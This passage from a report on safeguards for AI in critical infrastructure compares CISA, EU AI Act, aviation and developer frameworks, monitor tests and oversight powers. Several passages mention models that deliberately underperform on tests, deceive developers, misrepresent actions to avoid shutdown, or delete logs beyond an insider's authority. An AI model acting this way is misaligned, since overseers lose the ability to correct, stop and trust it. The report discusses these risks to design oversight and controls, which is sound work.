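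The concept note mentions the need for explainability and deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output). One of its examples is AI that predicts and maintains system stability with "verifiable performance guarantees". Such guarantees would be hard to meet because, according to the nuclear regulators, nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. The profile will give operators something the general framework lacks if it can state what evidence would support a guarantee. Without that, suppliers will be free to interpret the word as they like.

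### Four principles for AI in operational technology

CISA's 2025 guidance is much closer to the work of a plant. It is organised around four principles.

**Understand AI.** Operators should learn how AI can fail, train their staff, and agree on responsibilities with the model's manufacturer, the equipment supplier and the installer. Staff should be able to check an AI output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, and know what to do if it is wrong. CISA expects predictive models to run near the equipment, while large language models mostly work in business systems on data that staff have exported from the plant. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

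Operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should find out where the supplier stores their data, whether the product needs an internet connection, and whether they can switch the AI features off. CISA also wants suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

Senior managers, plant engineers and cybersecurity staff should all take part in decisions about AI. Testing should move from simple simulations to realistic equipment outside production, and only then to the working plant. CISA notes that current international AI standards are mostly written for office and business computing, so operators have to judge which ones apply to a plant.

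**Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** CISA holds that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use. Operators should keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, log the AI's inputs and outputs, and include its possible failures in their safety procedures and incident plans. The logs should identify the AI separately, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or an ordinary program.

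CISA illustrates the second principle with a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The goals are to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and the system may use at most 80% of the network's capacity. Setting such targets before buying makes it easier to reject a product that does not meet them.

The example also shows how easily a risk assessment can overlook a risk. It lists only the risk that staff might replace equipment too early, but the model could also miss a failing generator. That would probably matter more if staff had cut back on inspections because they trusted the predictions.

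CISA's advice to compare false alarms with the number of real faults is especially useful. Suppose a company has 200 generators, of which two will fail in the next 30 days. A model that detects both failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy machines will produce about ten false alarms. Only about one alarm in six is real, even though the supplier can truthfully advertise that the model catches every failure.

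### Voluntary guidance and the pace of adoption

The CISA guidance imposes no requirements. Neither did its main American predecessor, a framework on roles and responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, published in November 2024. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first AI framework specific to US critical infrastructure. The framework divided voluntary responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. Developers, for example, were to test for ways their models could fail and support independent assessment of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure.

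DHS drew up the framework with an advisory board it had created in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, two months after the framework appeared. Because the framework is voluntary, companies can still use its division of roles, but it is now mainly of historical interest, and CISA's 2025 guidance does not include it in its list of resources.

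Pendleton and colleagues warn that AI adoption is outpacing safeguards. They expect AI to gradually replace human labour, which would leave people fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course. They therefore want action soon, before AI in infrastructure becomes too difficult and expensive to change.

Voluntary guidance is faster to produce than law. CISA and its partners published theirs two years before the EU's infrastructure rules are due to apply, and they can revise it without legislation. A careful operator can use it today and make parts of it binding on suppliers through contracts. But the operators most likely to cause an accident may be the ones that do not read it, and a small water company may have neither the staff to follow it nor the bargaining power to impose it on a supplier. Seven months after the guidance appeared, the Nozomi Networks survey found that few organisations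 had mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, so publishing good advice has not been enough.

### What AI developers' own policies assess

Companies that build the most capable general models also publish safety policies. A typical policy names a few dangers, such as cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, or help with making biological weapons. The company sets a capability threshold for each danger, tests whether a model has reached it, and promises extra safeguards if it has. Under Anthropic's policy of March 2025, for example, a model that crossed certain thresholds needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not provide that protection, it had to pause development.

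These tests are designed to show how much harm a model could do or help someone do, but a plant operator needs to know how reliably the model does one particular job. A model too weak to plan a cyberattack will stay below the developer's threshold, but it may also be too weak to read a pressure log correctly. A much stronger model might read the log well and still need strict safeguards for reasons unrelated to that task.

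A developer also cannot do the hazard analysis for every plant, so even a perfect policy would leave that to the operator. The policies matter for infrastructure mainly because an attacker could use a capable model against a power grid, and because an AI agent with access to a plant could behave in ways nobody intended. An operator can reasonably ask its supplier what the tests found about both risks, but the results would not show that the model can run plant equipment such as a boiler.

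### Whether these policies justify confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that the policies do not deal properly even with the dangers they are meant to cover. They reviewed documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dating from December 2023 to March 2025. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, but the views are their own. They think AI is very likely to cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction, but say readers need not agree to see the policies' weaknesses.

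Their main complaint is that developers list individual risks without estimating the total. None of the five policies states how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or describes a process for estimating it. The policies also don't adequately allow for tests that miss a dangerous capability. A model's failure on a test does not prove that it lacks the capability, since a better prompt or further training may bring it out. Some models may also deliberately underperform on tests.

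Collman and colleagues contrast this with older industries, which assume they have probably missed something important. When oil companies investigate accidents and near misses, they look for hazards missing from the formal list and add them, along with either a plan to reduce the risk or a manager's signed acceptance of it. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the danger was not well enough understood. Yet in the same policy it promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. Collman and colleagues see a contradiction, because a poorly understood danger may still be large.

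They also note that Anthropic removed an earlier commitment to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. A promise to stop is much harder to keep if stopping would ruin the company. A power company has a smaller version of this problem if it dismisses the staff who could run the plant without AI.

Even if any figure for the total risk would be a guess, Collman and colleagues say a company should publish it with the reasoning behind it, so that others can challenge both, and then update it. They point out that NASA often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. But NASA's engineers can draw on test data for many of a rocket's parts, while the nuclear regulators say they cannot quantify the chance of failure even for a single AI component. A made-up figure could create the false confidence that Collman and colleagues criticise. Their demand is more convincing as a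 way to expose a company's reasoning than as a source of numbers for a plant operator's risk calculations.

They do praise Anthropic for recognising that its tests may not reveal everything a model can do, and Google DeepMind for addressing the possibility that a model might deceive its developers. Some criticisms of particular wording may be out of date, because OpenAI issued a new version of its policy in April 2025 and Google DeepMind did so in September 2025. An operator should read its supplier's current policy and check whether it now states how much risk the company accepts and how often its tests might miss something.

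### Turning general duties into work at a plant

A duty to "manage risk" does not specify the pressure at which an engineer should disconnect the AI. Two companies can carry out the same duty in good faith, one by using a simulator and running six months of trials, the other by filling in a spreadsheet and holding a meeting. Duties to keep documents can also favour the company that writes best. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers the company's system for managing AI and does not establish that any particular model is safe.

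Supporters would say that the general duties are deliberately abstract because they are supposed to work together with technical standards for each sector. This works well for conventional equipment. The law can simply require a boiler to be safe because engineers have detailed standards for its steel, welds and valves. For AI in industrial plants, many of these standards are missing or unfinished, including most of the EU's harmonised standards and the functional safety specification TS 22440. For now, the general duties leave many of the hardest technical decisions to each operator.

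Even so, clear duties can prevent some failures that technical methods do not address. The change of fuel in the second winter is much less likely to go unnoticed if the contract for the boiler model names the person who must check for drift each month, sets the error rate at which that person must act, and requires the supplier to report faults found at other plants. The operator can write those terms without waiting for the EU's rules or NIST's profile, but it needs an engineer to choose the error rate and a manager who will accept the lost production when the model exceeds it.

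## Under what conditions may the AI act?

The error rate limit in that contract is a safety condition. The boiler model may keep moving the fuel valve while its error rate stays below the limit. Every framework contains conditions, but a pressure limit is much easier to check than a description of suitable weather or a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

### Five forms of safety condition

AMLAS states its conditions as context for the safety argument. The top claim is that the model meets its safety requirements in a defined environment, which Hawkins and colleagues require developers to describe explicitly. For a cancer-screening model, for example, developers must list the X-ray machines and settings it may work with. A model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 is sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand and capacity. The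 requirements for the model can be numerical. In one example, the box a model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person.

A hard limit outside the model does not need such a description. CISA tells operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. CISA leaves the figures to operators, who know what pressure or chlorine dose their plants can tolerate. In the earlier boiler example, the monitor had to disconnect the AI at 9.3 bar.

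In aviation, an operating domain defines the conditions under which the AI may act. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* asks the applicant to describe the operating conditions for the whole system, and then in more detail for the part that contains the model. The detailed description guides the choice of training data and the monitoring of inputs in service. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses such a domain for a camera system that finds the runway. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side. The runway must be fully visible in clear daylight, with no fog or rain.

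The EU AI Act allows a system to act within its intended purpose if the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider defines that purpose and decides what level of risk is acceptable.

AI developers use capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared five developers' policies as of autumn 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described their thresholds mostly in words, such as whether a model could significantly help someone cause severh harm. xAI set numerical limits, requiring its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Under the EU's code of practice for general models, thresholds should be clear and measurable and include safety margins, which verbal descriptions do not provide.

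| Form of condition | Who sets it | Numerical? | Time of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of a safety argument | Developer | Partly | Mainly before use |
| Hard limit outside the model | Operator, often with the supplier | Yes | During use, after tests of the limit itself |
| Operating domain | Applicant, subject to the regulator's approval | Mostly | Before and during use |
| Intended purpose and acceptable risk | Provider | Only in the provider's own tests | Mainly before sale, with monitoring afterwards |
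| Capability threshold | AI developer | Rarely | Mainly before release |

### Common ground and the real dispute

All five forms require someone to write down the condition before the AI starts work. All except capability thresholds also limit permission to a particular use or place, so under those four, a good test score never allows owners to run the model wherever they like. However, whoever sets the condition usually has a financial interest in making it lenient.

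The frameworks disagree about how much an operator can rely on knowing the model's limits. An engineer can enforce a pressure limit without understanding the model. A condition such as "only in circumstances that the training data covered" is much more demanding, because someone has to describe those circumstances and something has to detect when they no longer hold. EASA's approach depends on both the description and the detection. The nuclear regulators depend on them much less, since they prefer simple equipment that keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range.

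### How far testing can go

The dispute would matter less if long trials could show that a model hardly ever fails. If a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

To support a claim of no more than one failure in 10 million hours, the strict end of SIL 2 for a function in continuous use, an operator would need a trial of 30 million hours without a failure. That would take one unit 3,400 years, the same as for aviation's target for hazardous failures. A thousand identical units could do it in three and a half years, but a water plant has only one. If the trial includes a single failure, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

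Short trials support only weak claims about reliability. A year without failures shows, at 95% confidence, that a system fails no more than about once every four months on average. The chemical plant at Yokkaichi ran its AI controller for 35 days without a manual takeover. By itself, that shows at the same confidence only that takeovers happen no more than about once every 12 days.

The formula also assumes that the model stays the same and that future hours resemble the tested ones. Retraining the boiler model each spring restarts the count of tested hours, and a summer trial is weak evidence about January. Testing can't replace the operating domain, because a test result applies only to conditions like those in the test.

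### Describing where a model works

Engineers usually define the operating domain from expert knowledge. This works for ranges such as altitude but is much harder for combinations of conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, tried to derive the domain from recorded data instead. Their method gives each recorded state a small zone of influence and counts a new state as inside the domain if it is close enough to the recorded ones.

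The method was tested on aircraft collision avoidance, where the correct domain was already known. The test used 622,110 recorded states for a system that gives vertical advice and 385,925 for one that gives horizontal advice, then checked a million new points for each. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the true domain. But it recognised only 59% of the valid points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain.

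The loss in service should be smaller, since the researchers set the threshold to exclude about 10% of states like the recorded ones. The method also did much better than a simple boundary drawn around all the data. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical domain, the simple boundary still accepted 55% of the points in that region, while the method accepted 4%. Giving the method examples of what to exclude reduced its rate to about 0.6%.

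Christensen and colleagues point out that their method finds where data are dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. If a plant has often run in a dangerous state without an accident, that state will be inside the domain.

Training data may not match the written description of a domain, even a good one. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 synthetic training images against the position and angle limits of their runway domain and found that only 64% were within them. They removed the rest before training. They could not check weather conditions automatically because the images had no weather information. A similar problem can arise in flight, since a domain can include "no fog" as a condition even if nothing on the aircraft measures fog.

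### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 99% of the inputs that are outside the domain and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If one input in 10,000 is outside the domain, a million inputs give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs outside the domain | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 normal inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. At one input a minute, staff would get about 14 false alarms a day and one real alarm a week. The absence of an alarm is more reliable, because only about one in a million unflagged inputs is outside the domain. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 10,000 without lowering the detection rate.

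Requiring several alarms in a row would help only if the errors were independent, but a dirty lens that causes one error will probably cause another a minute later.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

EASA's guidance classifies monitors much as Adelard does, by whether they check the model's input, output or internal state, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). The internal check matters because the model can give a confident answer on a normal-looking image without detecting the features it usually relies on.

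Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that their model had never seen. One used position and angle data to check whether the aircraft was inside the operating domain. Another rejected images whose brightness, saturation, detail or number of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The last compared the model's internal values with those from cases it had got right. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all the images, and the last column follows from them:

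| Monitor | Model errors caught | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Similarity to training data | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model's internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so, and the error rate among the images they accepted was only slightly lower than before. Rejecting images at random would have left the error rate at 20.2%, so the domain check and the similarity check did little better than chance at picking out errors.

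The similarity check reacted more strongly to damaged images, though not consistently. With a medium defocus blur, it rejected every image, so it let no errors through but also rejected the 58% of images that the model still handled correctly. With a medium frosted-glass blur, it caught fewer than one in six errors.

Dario and colleagues conclude that these domain monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. Their test may understate what domain monitoring can do, because the monitors were simple ones chosen to illustrate the categories, and the model was small and judged by a strict standard. An aircraft also takes many images on each approach, so it can discard some. But a model good enough for service would make far fewer errors, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

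### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives one reason for these weak results. If a robot learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings, a black ceiling is unfamiliar but makes no difference to the task, so an alarm about it is useless. Missing an unfamiliar object that does matter is more dangerous, and such an object is hardest to detect when it shares its shape and texture with a familiar one. In their review, Hodge and colleagues found little work that verified these detectors in safety-critical fields.

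Another approach is to train a monitor to predict the model's mistakes directly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, 2026) did this for a model that finds people in photographs, a task similar to detecting pedestrians from a car. They labelled tens of thousands of images by whether the model had missed anyone, and trained the monitor on those labels. They tested it on 2,693 other photographs, setting the alarm threshold to reject about 5% of the images in which the model had found everyone.

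Without a monitor, the model found 64.3% of the people. Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised this to only 65.1–65.5% on the images they accepted. The trained failure predictor raised it to 84.5%.

The improvement mostly disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, the average share of people the model found rose from 29.1% without a monitor to 34.2% with the failure predictor. In bad weather, the most relevant case for a car, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Failure prediction therefore looks promising for mistakes like those in its training data, but an operating domain is supposed to protect against unfamiliar mistakes.

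### Tests on plant data

Industrial sensors produce simpler data than cameras, and process engineers have used statistical monitoring since the early 1990s. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on data from a simulated chemical process and from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. To represent cyberattacks, Blakely added the same kinds of artificial disturbance to both sets of data, such as a drifting sensor or small, plausible changes to a setting. In the main comparison, the disturbances stayed within each sensor's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not detect them.

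Blakely also fixed the false-alarm rate in advance at 0.1%, which would mean about ten false alarms a week for a detector that checks once a minute. On the simulator, the older statistical methods detected six of the seven disturbances every time. On the real plant's data, detection rates fell by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance, and neural networks did worst. Detectors that ranked high on the simulator still tended to rank high on the plant.

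An operator can therefore use a simulator to choose between detectors, but not to predict how often the chosen one will catch a problem. The study covered only one real facility, and nobody attacked it. Even so, it gives operators reason to be wary of a supplier's detection rate that comes only from simulation.

CISA suggests that operators can move from fixed set points to anomaly detection for their software safety thresholds as they gain experience. Blakely's results show that anomaly detectors can find disturbances that fixed limits miss, which supports adding detectors but not removing the fixed limits.

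### Detecting slow drift

When data drifts slowly, every individual input may look normal, so a drift detector compares a batch of recent data with a reference set and raises an alarm if they differ too much. False alarms add up when many sensors are checked frequently. If a water plant tests 50 sensors once a day and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will have at least one false alarm on about 40% of days, assuming the errors are independent.

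Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. The data were census records about income, so the results may not apply to a plant. The population stability index, a widely used measure, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 on average at every batch size, and detected the largest change tested on up to 90% of days. Another method raised almost no alarms and missed nearly all the real changes.

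Singh reports that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but make the detectors less sensitive. The published tables do not clearly support the claim about false alarms, since they show the same number of false-alarm days with and without the stricter thresholds. The effect of batch size is much clearer, and it matters for measurements that arrive slowly, such as laboratory tests of water samples, where a plant might need weeks to collect a usable batch.

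Fixed thresholds cause a further problem in industry, because normal production also changes the data. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) instead describes a system that divides past data into windows, measures how much each one differs from a baseline, and treats a new window as drift only if its difference is unusual compared with the past ones. This should reduce false alarms when a plant changes products every week. But if the system keeps adding new differences to the comparison during operation, it could come to treat a slow enough drift as normal.

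### What the experiments imply for each condition

Hard limits work best because they do not depend on recognising an unfamiliar situation. But Blakely's disturbances show that much can still go wrong within those limits.

An operating domain is most useful where its boundaries can be measured. Engineers can write and verify a rule for temperature, flow or distance from the runway. They should not assume an answer is correct because the input is inside the domain, since the runway model was wrong on almost a fifth of the images that passed the domain check. For conditions that no instrument measures, such as a hospital's admission policy, a named person has to look for changes.

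A safety case that relies on a detector should state the detector's performance as a separate claim, supported by evidence from the site where it will run. The claim should be specific enough for field data to disprove, such as "The system detects 90% of fuel changes within three days, with no more than one false alarm a week", rather than "The system will detect unfamiliar inputs", which is too vague to test. Providers under the AI Act could use similar figures to justify judging the remaining risk acceptable.

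Capability thresholds are largely unaffected because they do not depend on plant conditions. They are also easier to test, partly because some are so lenient. xAI's limit is 1 in 20, an error rate too high for any control room. The 3/n rule works for questions as well as hours, so a model would need to answer none of about 60 restricted questions in a row to support a claim that it meets that limit.

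### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers would first have to agree on how to score an alarm. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a window that opens when the drift starts and closes after a maximum delay. The first alarm inside the window counts as a detection, later ones as repeats, and any alarm outside the window as false. If a boiler changes fuel on 1 December and the maximum delay is three days, an alarm on 2 December is a detection and one on 9 December is a false alarm. In a safety test, the maximum delay should depend on how soon the drift could cause harm.

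The most useful trial would run on several real plants that the detector's developers had not used, with the false-alarm rate fixed in advance. It would also record whether the AI's output was wrong, so that flagging a harmless change, such as a black ceiling, would not count as a success. If detection rates stayed steady across plants at about one false alarm a week, operators would have good reason to give domain monitors a larger role in safety. If the rates varied as they did in Blakely's study, each plant would have to measure its own, and fixed limits would have to remain the main protection.

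Such a trial would need many unusual events. Researchers need about 300 independent events without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 1% of them. If one input in 10,000 is outside the domain, a plant that checks once a minute would take nearly six years to collect these, and longer if the events come in clusters. Plants could collect them sooner by pooling their records, but they would have to share data about their AI's failures.

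## Who decides, and who can overrule the AI?

When a drift detector sounds an alarm in the boiler's control room, the operator on shift needs to know whether they may take the fuel valve back from the model or must ring a manager first. Many frameworks deal with this under the heading of "human oversight", which covers four different powers:

- **Approving deployment:** deciding that the AI may do a stated job at all.
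- **Approving an action:** agreeing to a particular step before the AI carries it out.
- **Overriding:** replacing one of the AI's decisions while it stays in operation, for example by setting the valve to 40% open.
- **Stopping:** removing the AI from control, so that the fallback takes over.

The power to approve an AI system and the power to override it usually belong to different people, who have very different amounts of time to act. A board may study a boiler model for weeks before approving it, while an operator may have seconds to override it. When the model fails, the manager who approved it may be unavailable, and the operator who can stop it may have had no say in buying it.

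Some people outside the control room also have authority over the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers watch results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance officers provide further oversight by enforcing laws and contracts. A radiologist can correct an error in one AI-written report, but if the model misses the same kind of bleeding in every hospital, overriding it protects only that radiologist's patients. A system designer is needed to notice drift across many scans, and a compliance officer may be the one who orders retraining.

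### Levels of authority in aviation

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval, the two parties being the AI system and its user. Its 2024 guidance sorts systems by how much authority the user keeps:

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Predicts the path of a storm |
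| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Continues an automatic landing, which the pilot can abort |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and acts on them under supervision | Partial | Works as a virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Limited, after an alert | Flies one of a fleet of drones, whose flight an operator can end |
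| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Flies a drone with nobody involved |

The examples for 1A and 3B are illustrations, and the others come from EASA. At level 2A, the user can check every decision and step into every action. At 2B, the user can still step into every action, but the AI makes some decisions relatively independently. At 3A, the user can override only selected decisions, when safety or security requires it. An applicant who is unsure which level applies must assume the higher one, and a system with several functions takes the level of its most autonomous function.

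These levels describe what the user can do in principle, which may be far from what a busy person manages in practice. Suppose a model adjusts the boiler's fuel valve once a minute, or 480 times in an eight-hour shift. An operator who takes 30 seconds to check each adjustment would spend four hours of the shift checking. The system could qualify as 2A with one boiler per operator, but an operator with three boilers would need 12 hours to check every adjustment. The plant would then be running at 2B or 3A, even if it were documented as 2A.

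EASA has since acknowledged the problem, writing in its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and who remains responsible under advanced automation.

### Oversight modes for infrastructure

Sharma and Pursiainen propose four modes for critical infrastructure. They add full automation to the three human roles described earlier (in the loop, on the loop and in command) and match each mode to a type of work:

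- **Full automation** suits routine operation and physical reactions that are too fast for people, provided that the design and its safeguards assure functional safety.
- **A human on the loop** suits predictive maintenance and steady operation, where a supervisor can take over if the AI misreads the state of the plant.
- **A human in the loop** suits decisions with serious consequences, such as how to reconfigure a network and restore service after a failure.
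- **A human in command** suits crises and disaster recovery, where somebody has to answer politically, legally and ethically for the trade-offs.

Each mode gives people a different set of the four powers. A human in the loop approves actions, while a human on the loop can only override or stop them. A human in command sets the limits in advance. Under full automation, people mainly decide whether to deploy the system, so that decision has to cover everything the system might do.

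A plant can use several modes at once or switch between them. The boiler model could adjust the valve under supervision on a normal day but need approval for each change while engineers test a new fuel. Switching is risky because an operator who wrongly believes the model needs approval will not rush to stop it. The control room should therefore display the current mode at all times.

Sharma and Pursiainen also draw on ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on whether people can control an AI system. It focuses on whether people can observe the system and take over from it, how the system reacts to uncertainty, and how engineers verify all this. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor and interrupt the system and take control in time. This is a better test than the name of the mode, because an engineer can measure how long people need to take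 control.

### What the EU AI Act gives the overseer

The AI Act splits oversight between the provider, which must build the means for it, and the deployer, which must appoint the people to do it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must allow those people to interpret its output correctly, decide not to use the system, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The full wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, adds that the system must come to a halt in a safe state, so a button that only switched off the computer would not be enough for an aircraft in flight or a boiler full of steam.

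The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority and support matter as much as training, because an operator who knows how to stop the model may still wait too long if they expect a reprimand for the lost production.

Together, the two articles cover overriding and stopping the AI, but they do not generally require a person to approve each action. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Neither article sets a response time or a share of errors that the overseer must catch, so a provider could fit a stop button and a deployer could appoint a trained operator without either finding out whether the operator can press it in time.

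Article 14 also asks that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act gives providers too much of the responsibility for this awareness and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer often controls the context in which an overseer works. For example, a warning in the supplier's manual will not help much if a power company gives one person 200 recommendations to approve in one morning.

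### Limits on AI in control systems and on AI agents

CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop. It distinguishes passive AI, whose recommendations can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes, from active AI, which directly influences control. With active AI, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates the control logic itself, CISA recommends using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state as points where a person steps in.

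CISA advises plants to limit, not prohibit, AI actions taken without human approval, and some plants already allow them. The AI controller at the ENEOS chemical plant adjusts its column within fixed limits without asking for approval each time. Operators used to make these adjustments themselves, so requiring them to approve each one would have removed much of the benefit. CISA's advice makes most sense where a person has time to judge an action and the action is hard to undo, such as a change to the shutdown logic.

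The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are stricter about AI agents. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. An agent can still reach a dangerous step in the middle of a harmless task, so high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, need a person's approval beforehand. System designers or operators decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent could avoid review by classifying its own actions as minor.

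People can also use an agent to do things they are not authorized to do themselves. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives an agent broad access to its computers so that it can install security updates. An insider asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the insider was not authorized to delete them. Approving an action therefore includes checking who asked for it, and the guidance tells operators to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

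The guidance suggests requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. If three agents each wrongly approve 5% of bad actions, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only about one bad action in 8,000. But *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so requiring three agents to agree could be little safer than relying on one.

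According to the guidance, an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. A stop control should therefore work without the agent's cooperation, for instance by cutting off its access to the plant's network.

### Who holds each power

| Approach | Approves deployment | Approves an action | Overrides | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | Developer, ideally with a reviewer who can reject the case | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Depends on the system |
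| Functional safety | Engineers, often with an assessor or inspector | Run-time monitor, within fixed limits | Run-time monitor | Protection system or operator |
| Aviation guidance | Regulator | User at level 1, increasingly the AI from level 2 | User at level 2, and after an alert at 3A | User up to level 3A |
| EU AI Act | Provider or outside assessor, then the deployer | Nobody in particular | Person the deployer appoints | Person the deployer appoints |
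| CISA guidance | Plant's managers and engineers | Plant staff, for critical actions | Plant staff | Plant staff or an automatic threshold |
| Guidance on AI agents | Organisation, in stages | A person, for high-impact actions | Human supervisor | Human supervisor or an automatic pause |
| Developers' policies | AI developer, for the model's release | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Functional safety, unusually, gives most of the power to overrule the AI to equipment, while the AI Act gives it to a person. The two work well together in a boiler room, where a monitor can react to a pressure limit and an operator can react to a strange noise. Safety cases leave most of the powers unassigned because they argue for a particular design, so an operator who relies on a safety case has to add the names of those who hold them.

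### Is an override a real safeguard?

Supporters of human oversight point out that a person can notice things the model cannot detect, such as a smell of gas or a contractor standing too close to a valve. CISA adds that taking part in decisions keeps operators in practice for an emergency. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways in which oversight can reduce harm. In the least demanding, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In the next, the person detects the AI's errors. In the most demanding, the person corrects the errors and leaves good outputs alone well enough that the pair does better than either would alone.

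Critics reply that organisations often rely on human oversight without checking that it happens. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, says in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" that frees them from worrying about the AI.

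Aviation has a mild version of this mismatch at level 2B, where the user has only partial authority but, according to EASA, always remains accountable for the operation. This is fair if the pilot can intervene in every action, as the level requires. But if the virtual co-pilot acts faster than the pilot can follow, the pilot will be accountable for decisions they had no chance to make. EASA accepts that accountability will need to be rethought at level 3, but the problem can already arise at level 2B.

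The two sides mostly disagree about how well a particular person can detect an error and act on it in the time available. That ability can be measured. Engineers would not credit a relay with preventing accidents until they knew how often it failed, and they can treat an overseer the same way. An overseer who misses one error in five is useful but would not reach even SIL 1, which allows at most one failure in ten. A safety argument that relies on an override should include the overseer's miss rate and the evidence for it. Without that evidence, it is safer to count the override as an extra benefit and show that the plant is safe without it.

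### Novel crises and fast failures

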